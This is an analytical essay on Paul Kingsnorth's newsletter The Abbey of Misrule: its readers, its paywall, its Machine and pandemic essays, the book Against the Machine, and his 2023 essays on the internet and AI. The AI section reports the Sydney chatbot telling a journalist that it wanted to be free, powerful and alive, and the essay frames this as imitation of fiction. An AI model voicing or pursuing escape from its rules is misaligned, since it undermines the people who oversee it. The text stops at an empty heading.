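# Paul Kingsnorth's newsletter The Abbey of Misrule: its essays, its readers and its part in Against the Machine

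## The newsletter, its author and its readers

*The Abbey of Misrule* is a newsletter that the English writer Paul Kingsnorth started in early 2021 on Substack, a platform through which writers email their work to readers and can charge for it. For two years, most of what he published there was about thirty essays on "the Machine", his name for power, wealth, ideology and technology working together, he says, to replace nature with technology and make humans into gods. He rewrote those essays as a book, *Against the Machine* (2025). Since mid-2023 he has mostly published Christian writing in the newsletter. Readers could comment on the essays as they came out, long before the book existed. Whether those readers tested the book's arguments depends largely on who they were and on who could read and comment.

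### The author and the first essay

In the 1990s Kingsnorth joined road blockades and protests at world trade summits, as McKenzie notes in *The Active Voice*, Substack's interview podcast. Late in that decade he was deputy editor of *The Ecologist*. In 2009 he and Dougald Hine launched the Dark Mountain Project, which asked why writers were not writing as if ecological collapse were real. A year later he announced that he was withdrawing from campaigning. The Nation's *Paul Kingsnorth's England* records that Naomi Klein eventually accused him of "giving up". By then he was also a novelist. *The Wake* (2014), a story of the Norman Conquest in a half-invented Old English, was longlisted for the Booker Prize and became the first part of a trilogy. He lives with his family on a few acres in the west of Ireland, with some hens and a compost toilet. He practised Zen Buddhism for five years and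 tried Wicca, among other things, before turning to Christianity in 2020, to his surprise. Kingsnorth writes in *Occasionally Asked Questions*, on his website, that he was baptised in the Eastern Orthodox Church in January 2021.

Kingsnorth had meanwhile tried to stop writing. *Savage Gods* (2019), his short memoir of a personal crisis, is largely about a writer who no longer trusts words. After it, he vowed to write nothing new for a year and a day. He kept the vow, but when it ended he still had no words. He thought about gardening or working in a shop, although writing and teaching were his family's only income. He tells this story in *Under the Spreading Walnut Tree*. A Front Porch Republic review of his work, *The Word and the Machine*, identifies that essay as the newsletter's first.

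The essay dates from the first months of 2021. Kingsnorth writes in it that he became an Orthodox Christian "earlier this year", so it came after his January baptism, and a blog post of 22 April, Confiteri's *Paul Kingsnorth* (2021), quotes from "one of his first Substack essays". He has also said that he was baptised a few months before he began the newsletter, so March or April is the most likely guess.

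The walnut tree comes from a poem George Orwell wrote in the 1930s about the happy vicar he might have been two hundred years earlier, watching his walnuts grow. Orwell would have preferred a garden, but he lived in the time of Hitler and Stalin. Kingsnorth offers a similar excuse on a smaller scale. The culture war had reached England from America, and then came the pandemic, which in his view sped up the growth of digital surveillance and control. He found he could not stay out of it. He proposed an essay every fortnight for "the next year or so", first analysing what had gone wrong and then suggesting some possible responses. He already had a book at the back of his mind, writing that if the project came together, it might turn into "something more substantial".

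"I am writing to find out what it is that I think", Kingsnorth wrote, adding that he was not writing to please anyone and that people who disliked the result were welcome to storm out. He also hoped for a good conversation with subscribers and said he would welcome disagreement, but he would take commenting rights away from anyone who brought in "fragmentary oppositions". He borrowed the phrase from the Situationists, a group of French-inspired radicals who held that surface political quarrels keep the system running. The rule is understandable, given what comment sections are like, but it also let him decide which objections counted as quarrels. On several of his subjects, above all the pandemic, serious objections overlapped with the culture war.

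### The name and the two phases

Abbeys of misrule were groups that irreverent townspeople set up in late medieval France to mock the powers of the day by turning the world upside down. Kingsnorth keeps the name and the mockery of the powerful, but he argues in *Welcome to the Abbey*, the newsletter's "about" page, that misrule is now the normal condition of the West. He thinks people need an abbey in the older sense, a place in which to "re-establish some semblance of sanity".

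Kingsnorth divides the newsletter into two phases in *A Map of the Abbey* (2026), a guide to help readers find their way through five years of posts. The first phase was about the Machine and the second about "the Christian Mysteries". He finished the series on the Machine in mid-2023, took the rest of the summer off and returned in September with saints' lives, pilgrimages to holy wells and a Christian book club.

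The phases overlap more than the map suggests. Kingsnorth was a baptised Christian before he began writing the first phase, and in *Into the Desert, Into the Woods*, the 2023 post that announced the change, he admitted that he had found it "harder and harder not to write" as one. He also continued to discuss the Machine afterwards. He recorded six podcast conversations about it to promote the book, and in February 2026 he published *Writers Against AI*, which launched a campaign. Still, in 2023 he thought he was taking a risk, and told readers that perhaps only a hundred of them would follow him into the desert.

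### Taking part, and paying for it

A reader joins by giving an email address, and payment is optional. Posts arrive by email and remain on the website, where readers can discuss them. Readers also choose the topics for the salon, a monthly open discussion that Kingsnorth, in *The Monthly Salon* for May 2026, called the part of the Abbey "conducted by you, my loyal readers". The conversation covers many subjects. One newcomer that month wrote that *Against the Machine* had made a big impression on them in their job at a huge utility, where everyone had to work harder each day just to keep up. Another reader had come back from Greece full of admiration for a country that keeps its churches open. Under the *Monthly Salon* for April 2026, someone complained that technology companies keep stealing names from Tolkien, and a reader in Cornwall asked Kingsnorth why he kept going to Norfolk for saints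 when Cornwall was "just stiff with" them. The salon is sociable and often charming, but it has obvious limits as a test of a theory of civilisation because nobody has to address the theory.

The comments under the essays themselves are the better place to look, but money matters here. During the Machine series, the newsletter mostly followed the usual Substack model. In a post from one early spring, Kingsnorth told readers that the next essay would go to paying subscribers, and sent everyone a list of other newsletters in the meantime. His "about" page still describes this older offer, in which paying subscribers receive everything and can join the conversation under each piece, while free ones receive "some of my work". So a sceptic who wanted to argue with a typical Machine essay may first have had to pay Kingsnorth. Some surely did, but the arrangement favours people who already liked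 what they had read. Hart, another Substack writer who shares Kingsnorth's faith, describes first "gleaning freely on the boundaries" of the Abbey, then buying a subscription and gaining access to the whole archive.

Kingsnorth has since loosened the terms. In summer 2023 he suspended everyone's payments until September because he did not want people paying him while he was not writing. In *The Monthly Salon* for February 2026, he announced that all his writing would be free to read from that year on, supported by subscriptions and one-off donations from those who could afford them. In March he called this an "experiment" with a new funding model. More committed readers can become Founder Members, who get four online gatherings a year with him and a discount on his writing course. By June, when he was recovering from burnout and finishing a book about saints, he was thanking people who had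 kept paying although he had published very little, which makes the arrangement look more like patronage than a sale.

Some of the newsletter was not free, or did not stay free for long. A copy of an older essay about the saints series, stored in May 2026, breaks off with Kingsnorth's offer of a seven-day free trial. *Kingdom of Trees* (2026), the thirteenth of the saints' lives, went out on 24 June with the label "Paid". It stopped after a few paragraphs and offered readers a choice between continuing for free, courtesy of Kingsnorth, and buying a subscription. In May he had described his writing as "currently" free and promised news about the summer, so the experiment may already have been narrowing.

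In the same February post he said he would no longer use Notes, Substack's feed of short posts, and had closed the newsletter's chat room after spammers, probably AI bots, got into it. He thought Substack was turning into "just another social media site", and if that continued he might go elsewhere, "or nowhere at all". Readers could then answer him publicly on Substack only in the comments and the salon.

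### How many readers

By his own count, Kingsnorth had 41,000 subscribers in mid-2023 and nearly 85,000 in early 2026, so the audience roughly doubled after he finished the series that had made the newsletter well known. The Lumen Christi Institute's undated biographical note, *Paul Kingsnorth*, puts the number at over 70,000.

All three numbers cover everyone who has signed up, including people who never open the emails. In 2023 Kingsnorth said only that "some of you" paid, and he gives no number in the later posts, so claims of a large paid readership have no figures to support them. Substack's rule of thumb, as Fortune (2021) reported it, was that 5 to 10 per cent of free readers become paying ones. Times Higher Education's *Is Substack a brave new world for academic publishing?* describes another writer with 40,000 subscribers, of whom 1,865 paid, a little under 5 per cent. Rates like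 those would give Kingsnorth somewhere between 1,900 and 4,100 paying readers at the end of the Machine series. This is a guess based on newsletters in general and could be badly wrong about his. It is no use for 2026, when people could read nearly everything without paying.

Likes and comments show reader activity more directly. The figures below come from Kingsnorth's archive page as it stood in June 2026, assuming the numbers beside each post follow Substack's usual order.

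| Post | Date | Subject | Likes | Comments | Comments per 100 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Vaccine Moment, part one* | Nov 2021 | The pandemic | 760 | 728 | 96 |
| *The Jellyfish Tribe* | Mar 2023 | Ways of refusing the Machine | 453 | 222 | 49 |
| *The Universal* | Apr 2023 | The internet | 925 | 349 | 38 |
| *The West Must Die* | May 2023 | The end of Western culture | 607 | 315 | 52 |
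| *Into the Void* | Aug 2024 | Whether the West is now pagan | 656 | 243 | 37 |
| *Writers Against AI* | Feb 2026 | The campaign | 1,144 | 148 | 13 |

The pandemic essay drew nearly as many comments as likes, and more than twice as many comments as any other post in the table. Kingsnorth disclaimed any expertise about the virus or the vaccine, and said the essays in that set were about the "systems of authoritarian control" for which both had served as a pretext. *Writers Against AI*, by contrast, has the most likes and the fewest comments. It also has 340 restacks (shares within Substack), against 87 for *The Universal*. It is a campaign post, which readers pass on and have less reason to argue with.

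The column of likes is not a reliable ranking of popularity, because the audience was growing all the time. *The West Must Die* has 607 likes and appeared when there were about 41,000 subscribers, a rate of 1.5 per cent. *Writers Against AI*, the post with the most likes, has about twice as many, but it appeared when there were nearly 85,000 subscribers, so its rate is slightly lower, at 1.3 per cent. These rates are rough, since older posts have had years to collect likes from people who joined later, and some posts may have been open to everyone while others were not.

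The fall in comments is harder to explain, because a growing audience should produce more of them. Of the twelve top posts listed on the archive page, the four from 2025 and 2026 have the fewest comments, between 100 and 148 each. The saints' lives have fewer still. Seven instalments on Kingsnorth's *Wild Saints* page, dated from June 2024 to March 2026, have between 25 and 76 comments each, and between 226 and 323 likes. The drop need not mean that readers lost interest, since a story about a hermit gives them less to dispute than an essay about vaccine passports. But discussion was heaviest while Kingsnorth was writing what became the book, so if readers influenced his arguments, they most likely did so then.

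The comment total doesn't show whether readers pushed Kingsnorth. The 728 comments could come from 728 people or from a few dozen replying to each other, and a harsh criticism of an essay counts the same as a thank-you.

### Who they are

Kingsnorth says his readership includes many Christians of differing backgrounds, as well as "Buddhists, Sufis, pagans, atheists, Jews" and plenty of people with no spiritual label. This is his impression, and he cites no survey. The list is worded the same in the 2023 announcement and on the "about" page, so we can't tell from it how the mix may have changed as the readership doubled and the subject became more openly Christian.

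Other accounts point to Christian readers. One commenter under the first essay, who had found Kingsnorth through the blog of the American Christian writer Rod Dreher, welcomed him to the faith; another quoted the Book of Revelation. The leader of an international church in a capital city found him in a similar way. In The Simple Pastor's *Kingsnorth & the great unsettling*, he says he had never heard of Kingsnorth until a friendly churchman, then Dreher, then Alan Jacobs mentioned him within a short time. He later paid for a subscription, and in The Simple Pastor's *From the newsletters* he said he had never regretted it. He also guessed, correctly, that the essays would become chapters of a book. A reader commenting under the 2026 guide credits one of the Machine essays with starting a journey into the Orthodox Church. Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025) observes that Christians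 in particular have treated Kingsnorth as a prophet.

Readers also came to the newsletter by a second route. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* links the rise of newsletters like this one to the pandemic, when writers who had fallen out with mainstream outlets moved to Substack and readers followed because the work was unwelcome elsewhere. The 728 comments on the vaccine essay fit that account but do not prove it. Readers who come for that reason may dispute a great deal, but they are unlikely to start out trusting the institutions Kingsnorth attacks.

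None of this makes his list wrong, because believers who found a fellow believer are more likely to write about it than a contented atheist is. Atheists do appear, too. When Kingsnorth announced in 2023 that he was finished with collapse and would write about God, one commenter replied that they might not share his faith but thought he had chosen the right direction, because after a while even looking at the Machine feeds it.

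## The Machine essays of 2021 to 2023 and the book made from them

When Kingsnorth finished the series he wrote a guide to it, *The Tale of the Machine*. He seems to have posted it on 29 June 2023, the feast of St Paul, since readers' comments wish him a happy name day. Upcarta, a site where people collect articles, reproduces the two paragraphs in which he defines his subject. He calls the replacement of nature by technology "the ultimate project of modernity", meant to rebuild the world "in purely human shape", and the Machine is the "nexus" that has grown up to carry it out. In his account, the Machine abolishes limits of every kind, including borders, categories, essences and truths. It uproots older ways of living in the name of individual freedom and leaves people believing they can make anything they want.

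Smartphones, governments and banks are all parts of the Machine, but none of them is the Machine itself. UnHerd (2023), the British online magazine that ran shorter versions of several of the essays, points out that D. H. Lawrence and George Orwell used the name before Kingsnorth. At an event the magazine held that May, he defined the Machine more loosely as "this giant technocratic monster of a culture that we've built".

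### The order of the argument

Kingsnorth starts with the decline of the West. In *The Faustian Fire* (Kingsnorth, 2021), an essay from the spring of 2021, he asks why Western elites seem ashamed of the West, and turns to Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*. Spengler held that a culture grows out of a place and its peasantry, develops around one idea, then hardens into a "civilisation" of giant cities where money decides everything. The West's idea was endless expansion, which Spengler called "Faustian". Kingsnorth concludes that the culture war is a symptom of an old illness, not its cause. He allows that academic historians could "kick a hundred holes" in Spengler's details but finds the broad trajectory hard to dispute. The concession is odd because the trajectory is a generalisation from those details.

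The next essay, *The Dream of the Rood*, is subtitled *Who sits on the empty throne?* and gives the cause. Kingsnorth argues that every culture has a throne at its centre, and that people take their instructions from whoever sits on it. In the West that was Christ. He says that for this purpose it does not matter whether Christianity is true. He draws on the historian Christopher Dawson for the claim that only the Church ever gave the West unity, and on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre for the idea that moral rules can outlive the beliefs that once made sense of them and then be easily overthrown.

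MacIntyre's example comes from Polynesia. Captain Cook's sailors asked why men and women could not eat together, and were told only that it was taboo. A few decades later, parts of Polynesia gave up their taboos with few obvious consequences, and missionaries filled the gap. Kingsnorth thinks the same thing has been happening in the West since at least the 1960s. In his account, revolutionaries from 1789 to 1968 pulled down the old order hoping for freedom and equality, but money took its place. The Polynesian example suggests that rules can outlast the reasons for them. It is poor evidence for the "deep and lasting trauma" that he says follows when a sacred order breaks, because the Polynesians dropped their taboos without much visible upset.

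Several essays then cover the centuries between. Kingsnorth later summarised those centuries, from medieval Christendom through the Reformation and the Enlightenment to empire and science, in a single sentence with links to *The Dream of the Rood*, *A Thousand Mozarts*, *Come the Black Ships* and *Do What Thou Wilt*. When he names the Machine itself, he links to *Blanched Sun, Blinded Man*. On technology, he draws on writers he had studied at *The Ecologist* in the 1990s, chiefly Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul. Mumford, an American historian, argued that the first great machine was made of people, the labourers whom the pharaohs organised to build pyramids. Ellul, a French sociologist, used "technique" to mean the search for the most efficient method in every part of life, which continues until efficiency is the only standard left.

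*The Great Unsettling* deals with the uprooting of people and draws on Simone Weil, the French philosopher who treated roots as a basic human need. In the version that UnHerd ran in September 2021, Kingsnorth calls Western elites the children of globalised capitalism, who have turned their rootlessness into an ideology. He does not blame the West alone, citing India's treatment of its tribal peoples since independence. "They — we", he writes, are both perpetrators and victims.

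He gave the same step more historical support in February 2023, in an UnHerd essay against Progress. The essay draws on Craig Calhoun's study of the English workers who fought the factory system before it became dominant. An artisan weaver lived, worked, traded, raised children and grew food in one place. The factory separated these activities and left the home as mostly a place to sleep. Calhoun calls the people who resisted "reactionary radicals" and says they were defending a "moral economy" in which trade served the community. They did not object to all machinery. This is the most solid part of the series because it has a date, a cause, and identifiable winners and losers.

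The last step is that progress became a religion, and *What Progress Wants* carries it.

### "What Progress Wants"

*What Progress Wants*, an essay from the spring of 2022, opens with Kingsnorth beside a campfire, drinking beer with a friend who says he feels as if he were living in 1913. Both men sense that something lies behind the lockdowns, the shortages and the war in Europe, but neither can say what.

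Kingsnorth then cites four writers. René Guénon, a French mystic who became a Sufi Muslim, thought the modern age deserved to be called "Satanic" because it presents lies as truth. Ivan Illich, an unorthodox Catholic, thought the churches, and later the liberal states, had turned Christ's freely given love into compulsory institutions, and he called the result Anti-Christ. Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* calls industrial America Moloch, after a god who demands human sacrifice. Kevin Kelly, a Silicon Valley writer, holds that technology has become a partly autonomous system, the "technium", which "often follows its own urges", and unlike the other three he is cheerful about it. Kingsnorth treats all four as describing one force, which he gives the milder name Progress, and asks what it wants.

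Most of the answer comes from Augusto Del Noce, an Italian philosopher. In Del Noce's account, modern people believe they live after a complete break with the past, which rules out above all the supernatural. Science takes over the authority that the Church once had, while the churches turn to politics and social work. People still need what religion gave them, so they look for it in revolution. Revolution dissolves faith, family and nation but leaves capitalism standing. In the end no legitimate authority remains, only power, which managers and global corporations hold. Throughout the account Kingsnorth repeats a refrain that progress wants the end of history, then the death of God, then permanent revolution. In the last of the refrain's nine versions, progress wants "to replace us".

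The essay is powerful, and the reader who told Kingsnorth in 2026 that one of his essays had led to the Orthodox Church meant this one. But its argument has a gap. Its four witnesses disagree about nearly everything. Illich thought this the most Christian epoch in history, Del Noce thought it had shut religion out, and Kelly likes where it is going. All four felt some force at work, but that doesn't show they felt the same one. Kingsnorth also leaves open whether people created the force, whether it was always there, or whether human systems have just become too complex to steer. If the last is right, the refrain is a figure of speech, because a system can be beyond anyone's control without wanting anything, as a traffic jam is.

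In the newsletter he at least marked this as a thought experiment: "Humour me. Imagine for a moment that some force is active". The UnHerd version of May 2022 is shorter, less strange and less tentative. It drops the request to humour him. Kingsnorth writes there that events increasingly seem, maybe just to him, to be happening independently of human action. This version also omits the campfire and four of the nine refrains, including the one in which Progress wants colonisation.

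Readers' comments were mostly friendly. One reader went further than Kingsnorth in blaming the rich and powerful, whom he called "glorified sociopaths". Another politely raised a real difficulty, observing that the ancient Greeks colonised too and that Aristophanes already despaired of corrupt democracy, so perhaps technology is not changing people as radically as they like to think.

### The pandemic

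By November 2021 Kingsnorth had spent about six months on the history of the Machine and was planning to describe it at work in the present, but the pandemic interrupted this plan. In the first of the three essays in *The Vaccine Moment*, which he later collected as an ebook, he calls the pandemic "the perfect controlled experiment" for the Machine's next stage, so it seems fair to treat the essays as a test of his theory.

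Kingsnorth says his indecision ended when Austria locked down its unvaccinated citizens and Australia was moving infected people into quarantine camps. In Ireland, infections were climbing even though more than 94 per cent of adults had been vaccinated and the rest had been shut out of much of society for six months. He announced that he was unvaccinated and meant to stay so. His case against digital vaccine passes rests mainly on the claim that the vaccines "do not prevent transmission". If vaccinated people can spread the virus, he argues, the passes protect nobody and must be meant for control.

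That is too quick, because a vaccine that merely lowered the chance of catching the virus or passing it on would still give a government some reason for passes. That reason might not justify the loss of liberty, but to show this he would have to discuss how much protection the passes gave, and he doesn't. He also wonders why Africa, with 6 per cent of its people vaccinated, had suffered less than richer places, without mentioning how young its population is.

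His argument about habit is stronger. He argues that once people carry a health pass on their phones, states and companies will find other uses for it. The European Union had been preparing vaccination passes since 2018, and a trial linking digital identity to vaccination had begun in Bangladesh in 2019. None of this requires a plot. In the third essay he reads *Covid-19: The Great Reset*, by Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum, and finds it mostly dull. He concludes that nobody is directing events, because "there is only the Machine". Yet he also writes of a "trigger event" and a "techno-coup", which are hard to imagine without someone planning them.

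The second essay is the fairest of the three. Kingsnorth argues that people understood the same virus through different stories. Someone who had lost a relative would have little patience with sceptics, while someone locked out of ordinary life would resent being told to follow the science. He thinks both reactions are reasonable. In the first essay, he had already admitted seeking out sources that confirmed what he believed.

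"It is not an accident, and it is not temporary", he wrote of the new system in November 2021. In January 2022 he added that within twelve months it would be clear whether the controls had faded away or, as he thought more likely, become permanent. By that test he was mostly wrong. Ireland stopped asking for passes in pubs and restaurants that same January, and Austria suspended its general vaccine mandate in March and repealed it in the summer. The exclusions that had frightened him ended, but the EU's certificate technology survived, and the World Health Organization took it over in 2023 as the basis for a global system.

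Part one probably drew so many comments because it dealt with a decision its readers had all recently faced, and because it travelled far beyond the usual subscribers. Kingsnorth reports that huge numbers of people thanked him, some calling the essays life-saving, and that many others called him a paranoid conspiracy theorist whose words would lead to mass death. He had tried to head off the medical argument by writing that readers could dispute his choice and everyone could throw studies at one another, but it would all miss the mark "because the vaccine is not the point". This defence is too broad, because his case against the passes depends on a medical claim about transmission, and readers who challenged that claim were addressing his argument.

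Kingsnorth writes on the ebook's page that the response persuaded him to collect the three essays in a free ebook. The page and the ebook both date the essays to December 2021, but the newsletter's archive dates part one to 24 November. In the third essay, Kingsnorth describes the first as a month old, so the set ran from late November to around Christmas.

### What readers pressed him on

After this interruption he returned to the plan. *The Nation and the Grid*, about real and fake countries, went to paying subscribers in September 2022. *There Were Giants in the Earth* was the first of three essays that ended the second part of the series. It begins with his childhood hatred of cars and the familiar problem that new roads worsen traffic, which creates a need for more roads. In the 2023 essays he turned to the internet and to ways of refusing the Machine.

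Kingsnorth tells new subscribers that he hopes they will often "educate me". The best example in the comments under the 2023 summary is an exchange about causes. One reader, a Reformed Christian, blamed fallen human nature and greed, and argued that if the Machine disappeared, its victims would build another system just as bad. Another replied that greed is ancient but newly permitted, because the West renamed avarice "self-interest" and stopped counting it as a deadly sin. A third thought the real sin was pride, because the people who do the most harm usually believe they are doing good.

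If human nature is the cause, the Machine is only the latest form of an old failing, and the long history of lost thrones explains its shape but not why it exists. Kingsnorth could reply that the fall explains the appetite and that Christendom restrained it for a time. He could draw this answer from *The Dream of the Rood*, which opens with Eden and has people eating the fruit again and again.

Another reader disputed the definition, arguing that modernity substitutes man, the state and a falsified "nature" for God, rather than technology for nature, and that technology is just the golden calf. Others wondered whether the Machine would run short of energy, and worried that nuclear fusion might save it. In a less edifying comment, made during a discussion of usury, one reader traced many modern problems to the assimilation of the Jews.

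One person asked Kingsnorth, with some force, where all this insight left everybody. Kingsnorth, who had begun the series to find out what he thought, replied, "I don't know where it leaves you!" He added that he was in much the same place, but that the work had given him a clearer picture of his times.

At least one serious opponent argued with Kingsnorth outside the newsletter. John Michael Greer, an American writer on the occult, used his blog Ecosophia to attack a subscribers-only piece by Kingsnorth that Rod Dreher had quoted in part. Greer accused Kingsnorth of repeating a centuries-old polemic based on a falsehood, said he was pretty sure Kingsnorth knew this, and blamed the habits of converts.

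### The book

*Against the Machine* came out on 23 September 2025. Mere Orthodoxy's *Imagining Life Outside the Machine* lists the publisher as Thesis, the length as 368 pages and the price as $32. Freddie Sayers interviewed Kingsnorth that day for *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (2025) and introduced the book as the culmination of decades of thinking. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, though Kingsnorth gives no sales figures. His website lists six forthcoming translations, including Polish and Arabic.

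The 2021 essays put the death of Christendom first, but Kingsnorth's pitch for the rewritten book puts technology first. His website describes it as running from the first industrial revolution to artificial intelligence. The 2023 essays end on three goods worth holding on to (people, place and prayer), and the book seems to add a fourth, the past, which affects the argument.

The book kept the pandemic material. Cleveland Review of Books' *What Moloch Wants* quotes a passage in which Kingsnorth recalls "enforced medication on pain of job loss" and a merger of state, corporate and media power that he had associated only with totalitarian regimes. He was now remembering rather than predicting, but he had not softened the charge. The reviewer complains that half the book's energy goes into "culture-war axe-grinding", and that its petty, topical complaints sit badly beside the epic story. A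 fortnightly essay could reasonably respond to the week's news, but the same material looks smaller four years later in a book that covers centuries.

### Criticism of the diagnosis

The most damaging objection is that "the Machine" is too vague to explain anything. Kingsnorth calls it a nexus, a culture, a system of technocracy and a grid of technological control, and in *What Progress Wants* he says it may be a demon. The writer Daniel Pinchbeck, in his newsletter, paraphrases yet another definition, from the book, as a system of pure calculating intellect. If the Machine accounts for the defeat of the Luddites, motorway traffic, vaccine passes and arguments about gender, it is hard to think of anything in modern life that would count against the idea. Even opposite changes in personal freedom fit, since an increase can be explained as the Machine dissolving limits and a decrease as the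 Machine tightening control. One commenter under the 2023 summary embraces this as a paradox and says that a Machine society destroys freedom by promising more of it.

Kingsnorth half concedes the point. "We are all grasping here, trying to name something we cannot see", he writes in *What Progress Wants*. His defenders can say that he is describing, not explaining. *Choosing God or the Machine*, a review in Wayfare, treats his work this way, as a careful attempt to describe many of the bars of a prison. That seems the best way to read him. The name "the Machine" usefully groups things that people tend to complain about separately. When he does explain something, as with the weavers, he relies on the factory for the explanation, and the idea of the Machine adds little.

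The other common charge is that he idealises the past. Even the editors of a magazine that reprinted *The Great Unsettling* concede that his solutions are probably "romantic", and say they like them partly for that reason. But Kingsnorth opens that essay by saying that there is no such thing as a perfect society and that anyone who tries to build one will go mad or become a tyrant. In *The Dream of the Rood* he warns against making an idol of a past that regularly betrayed its own teachings, and he ends his Spengler essay by rejecting any return to the good old days. His comparison is still lopsided, because he lists what the weaver's family lost but doesn't mention how many of its children died.

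Cocker (2026), in *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?*, finds the book serious and rich in unsettling ideas, but the question in his title is fair. Spengler published in 1918 and Guénon in 1927. Kingsnorth takes the age of these warnings as a sign of foresight, though a sceptic could take it as evidence that they were about a century too early.

Some reviewers accept much of Kingsnorth's account of modern society but have reservations about his conclusions. Charles Haywood finds the book challenging. He says that Kingsnorth regards the fall of the modern West as both good and inevitable, but is not so sure himself. The reviewer for the Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain shares many of Kingsnorth's misgivings about modern society but still finds the book "disquieting".

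The New Atlantis reviewer is friendlier and presents the pandemic essays as a warning. The review quotes Kingsnorth's verdict that the global response was "pure technique, all the way down", which applies Ellul's idea to public health. This partly describes how governments behaved in 2021, when they turned to codes, scanners and targets. The review's title calls him a Cassandra, after the Trojan prophetess whose true warnings nobody believed, but the passes that Kingsnorth expected to last were already disappearing in the month he published the ebook.

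## The 2023 essays on the internet and artificial intelligence

In April 2023, a year after most of the vaccine passes had gone, Kingsnorth turned to the internet. His predictions about it have so far proved better than those about the passes, though not always for the reasons he gave. He posted *The Universal* on 13 April and its sequel, *The Neon God*, soon afterwards. In them he asks why digital technology feels so revolutionary, what impulse is driving it, whether talk of summoning a new being is only a metaphor, and how to live with the result. The first three questions lead him to the idea that people are building a body for something to live in. He answers the last with a programme of self-denial.

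In the shorter version that he later gave to The Free Press, an American online publication, Kingsnorth writes that "the internet and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race". He is adapting the first sentence of the manifesto by Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to people he associated with modern technology, and replacing the Industrial Revolution with the internet. Kingsnorth admits that his statement is extreme and says he won't try to prove it, but he does offer evidence, much of which readers can check.

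### From Sydney to Ahriman

His answer to the first question is artificial intelligence. His main evidence is a two-hour conversation between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, and Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft had built into its search engine. When Roose asked what it would do if it had no rules, Sydney produced a string of sentences about wanting to be free, powerful and alive, followed by a purple devil emoji. Kingsnorth's overwhelming impression was of "some being struggling to be born". He adds that this fear dates back at least to *Frankenstein*, which rather weakens his evidence. A chatbot learns to write from an enormous quantity of human text, including two centuries of stories about artificial creatures that resent their makers, and Roose's question more or less invited Sydney to produce another.

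Most of the other evidence comes from a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave to technology people in San Francisco. They describe social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, which humanity lost, and the new systems that generate text and images as the second. Kingsnorth adopts this scheme and their name for the new systems, "Golem-class AIs", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore. He leaves out Harris's caveat that he was not claiming these systems "have their own mind and have their own goals", only that they had shown abilities nobody had built in. Kingsnorth's readers needed that caveat because he goes on to suggest that a mind is developing.

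For the second question he goes back to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, who argued in the 1960s that every tool extends some human capacity. A club extends the fist and a wheel extends the legs. McLuhan thought that electric media extend the central nervous system, and that the final phase would be "the technological simulation of consciousness", in which the whole of society would share the process of knowing. This explains fairly well why computers feel different from looms, but not why people are building them, which is what Kingsnorth had asked. Harris and Raskin answer that a technology that confers power starts a race, and companies are racing. Kingsnorth dismisses "economic growth and efficiency and the rest" and looks for a deeper reason.

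Kingsnorth considers these machines by "reverting to premodern" ways of thinking. Older cultures believed in another realm, of demons and unseen powers, and he asks what would follow if the machines were coming from there. He turns first to a report by Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, who had asked many AI developers why they kept building something they thought might end in calamity. Klein wrote that they felt it was their duty to "usher" a new kind of intelligence into the world. Kingsnorth finds the verb interesting and asks who is being ushered in. But the verb was Klein's, from a sentence summing up many conversations that he himself called a "characterization". Kingsnorth has better evidence in the transhumanists, people who hope to surpass human limits through technology, because he can quote their own words. Martine Rothblatt says "we are making God", and Ray Kurzweil, when asked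 whether God exists, answers "Not yet". Still, two or three enthusiasts can hardly speak for an industry.

Kingsnorth then turns to Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian occultist who founded anthroposophy. In a lecture in Zurich in 1919, Steiner described three spiritual beings that act on human history. Lucifer draws people away from matter towards pure spirit. Ahriman, whom Steiner named after a Zoroastrian demon, is a being of pure matter, cold and calculating, at home in science, economics and machines. Christ holds the two in balance. Steiner said that Christ had already taken a body and that Ahriman had yet to do so. Kingsnorth reckons that, on Steiner's timetable, this is due about now.

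*The Computer and the Incarnation of Ahriman*, a 1986 paper by the computer scientist David Black, considered how Ahriman could take bodily form. Black had noticed that long hours at a computer made his thinking more exact, but also more superficial and less tolerant of ambiguity. He proposed that electricity was the beginning of Ahriman's "substantial body" and the computer his "functional body". As computers connected to each other, they would form a single global body for Ahriman to occupy. Black's observation about his own thinking is shrewd, but the rest of his argument depends on already believing in Ahriman.

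Kingsnorth puts McLuhan, the developers, Black and Kevin Kelly's self-organising "technium" side by side and finds "the same story" in all of them. He writes that the machines are a body "whose mind is in the process of developing". He had used this method a year earlier in *What Progress Wants*, and it has the same weakness here, because his sources agree only after he has reworded them. He credits McLuhan with the idea that digital technology is the nervous system of "some new consciousness", but in the passage he quotes, the nervous system is ours. He also changes the developers' new "intelligence" to a new "consciousness" from one page to the next, and still presents it as a quotation.

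### What he asserts and what he entertains

Kingsnorth asserts that the digital revolution is a spiritual crisis and that the Machine is "our new god". He finds it "obvious" that something is being ushered in, and he describes its nervous system and body without qualification. He asks whether it comes from a demonic realm but does not claim that it does. He treats Ahriman as a thought experiment, writing "I don't buy Steiner's theology", though the picture intrigues him.

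Kingsnorth sounds more cautious in the sequel, *The Neon God*. He recalls having "offered up the suggestion" that the world's digital infrastructure looks "unnervingly like" the body of some intelligence, and expects most people to call this overblown at best. The essay opens on Mount Athos, the Greek peninsula of Orthodox monasteries, where he spent five days in the summer of 2022. He "nearly fell over backwards" when he saw a monk pull a smartphone out of his black robes. He wondered who could make a stand if even the monks couldn't.

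Kingsnorth moves on from Athos to robot clergy. A machine called Mindar recites sutras in a Kyoto temple, and a German Protestant church has built BlessU-2, which forgives sins in five languages. He is very funny about these machines, and they support his narrower complaint that religious leaders treat technology as neutral. He is less convincing about the editor of a Christian magazine who asked ChatGPT for a sermon and was surprised when the program added a prayer. "Funny how that keeps happening", Kingsnorth remarks, but sermons often end with a prayer, so a program that imitates them will often add one too.

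Evidence can hardly settle the spiritual claim, because a believer can take rapid progress in the models as a sign that the being is waking up and a stall as a sign that it is biding its time. A Christian who believes in demons may find it plausible that they would use the internet, an atheist will not, and no experiment will change either one's mind. The factual claims, which Kingsnorth uses to show that a line has been crossed, can be checked. He took most of them from one talk.

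### Four claims that readers can check

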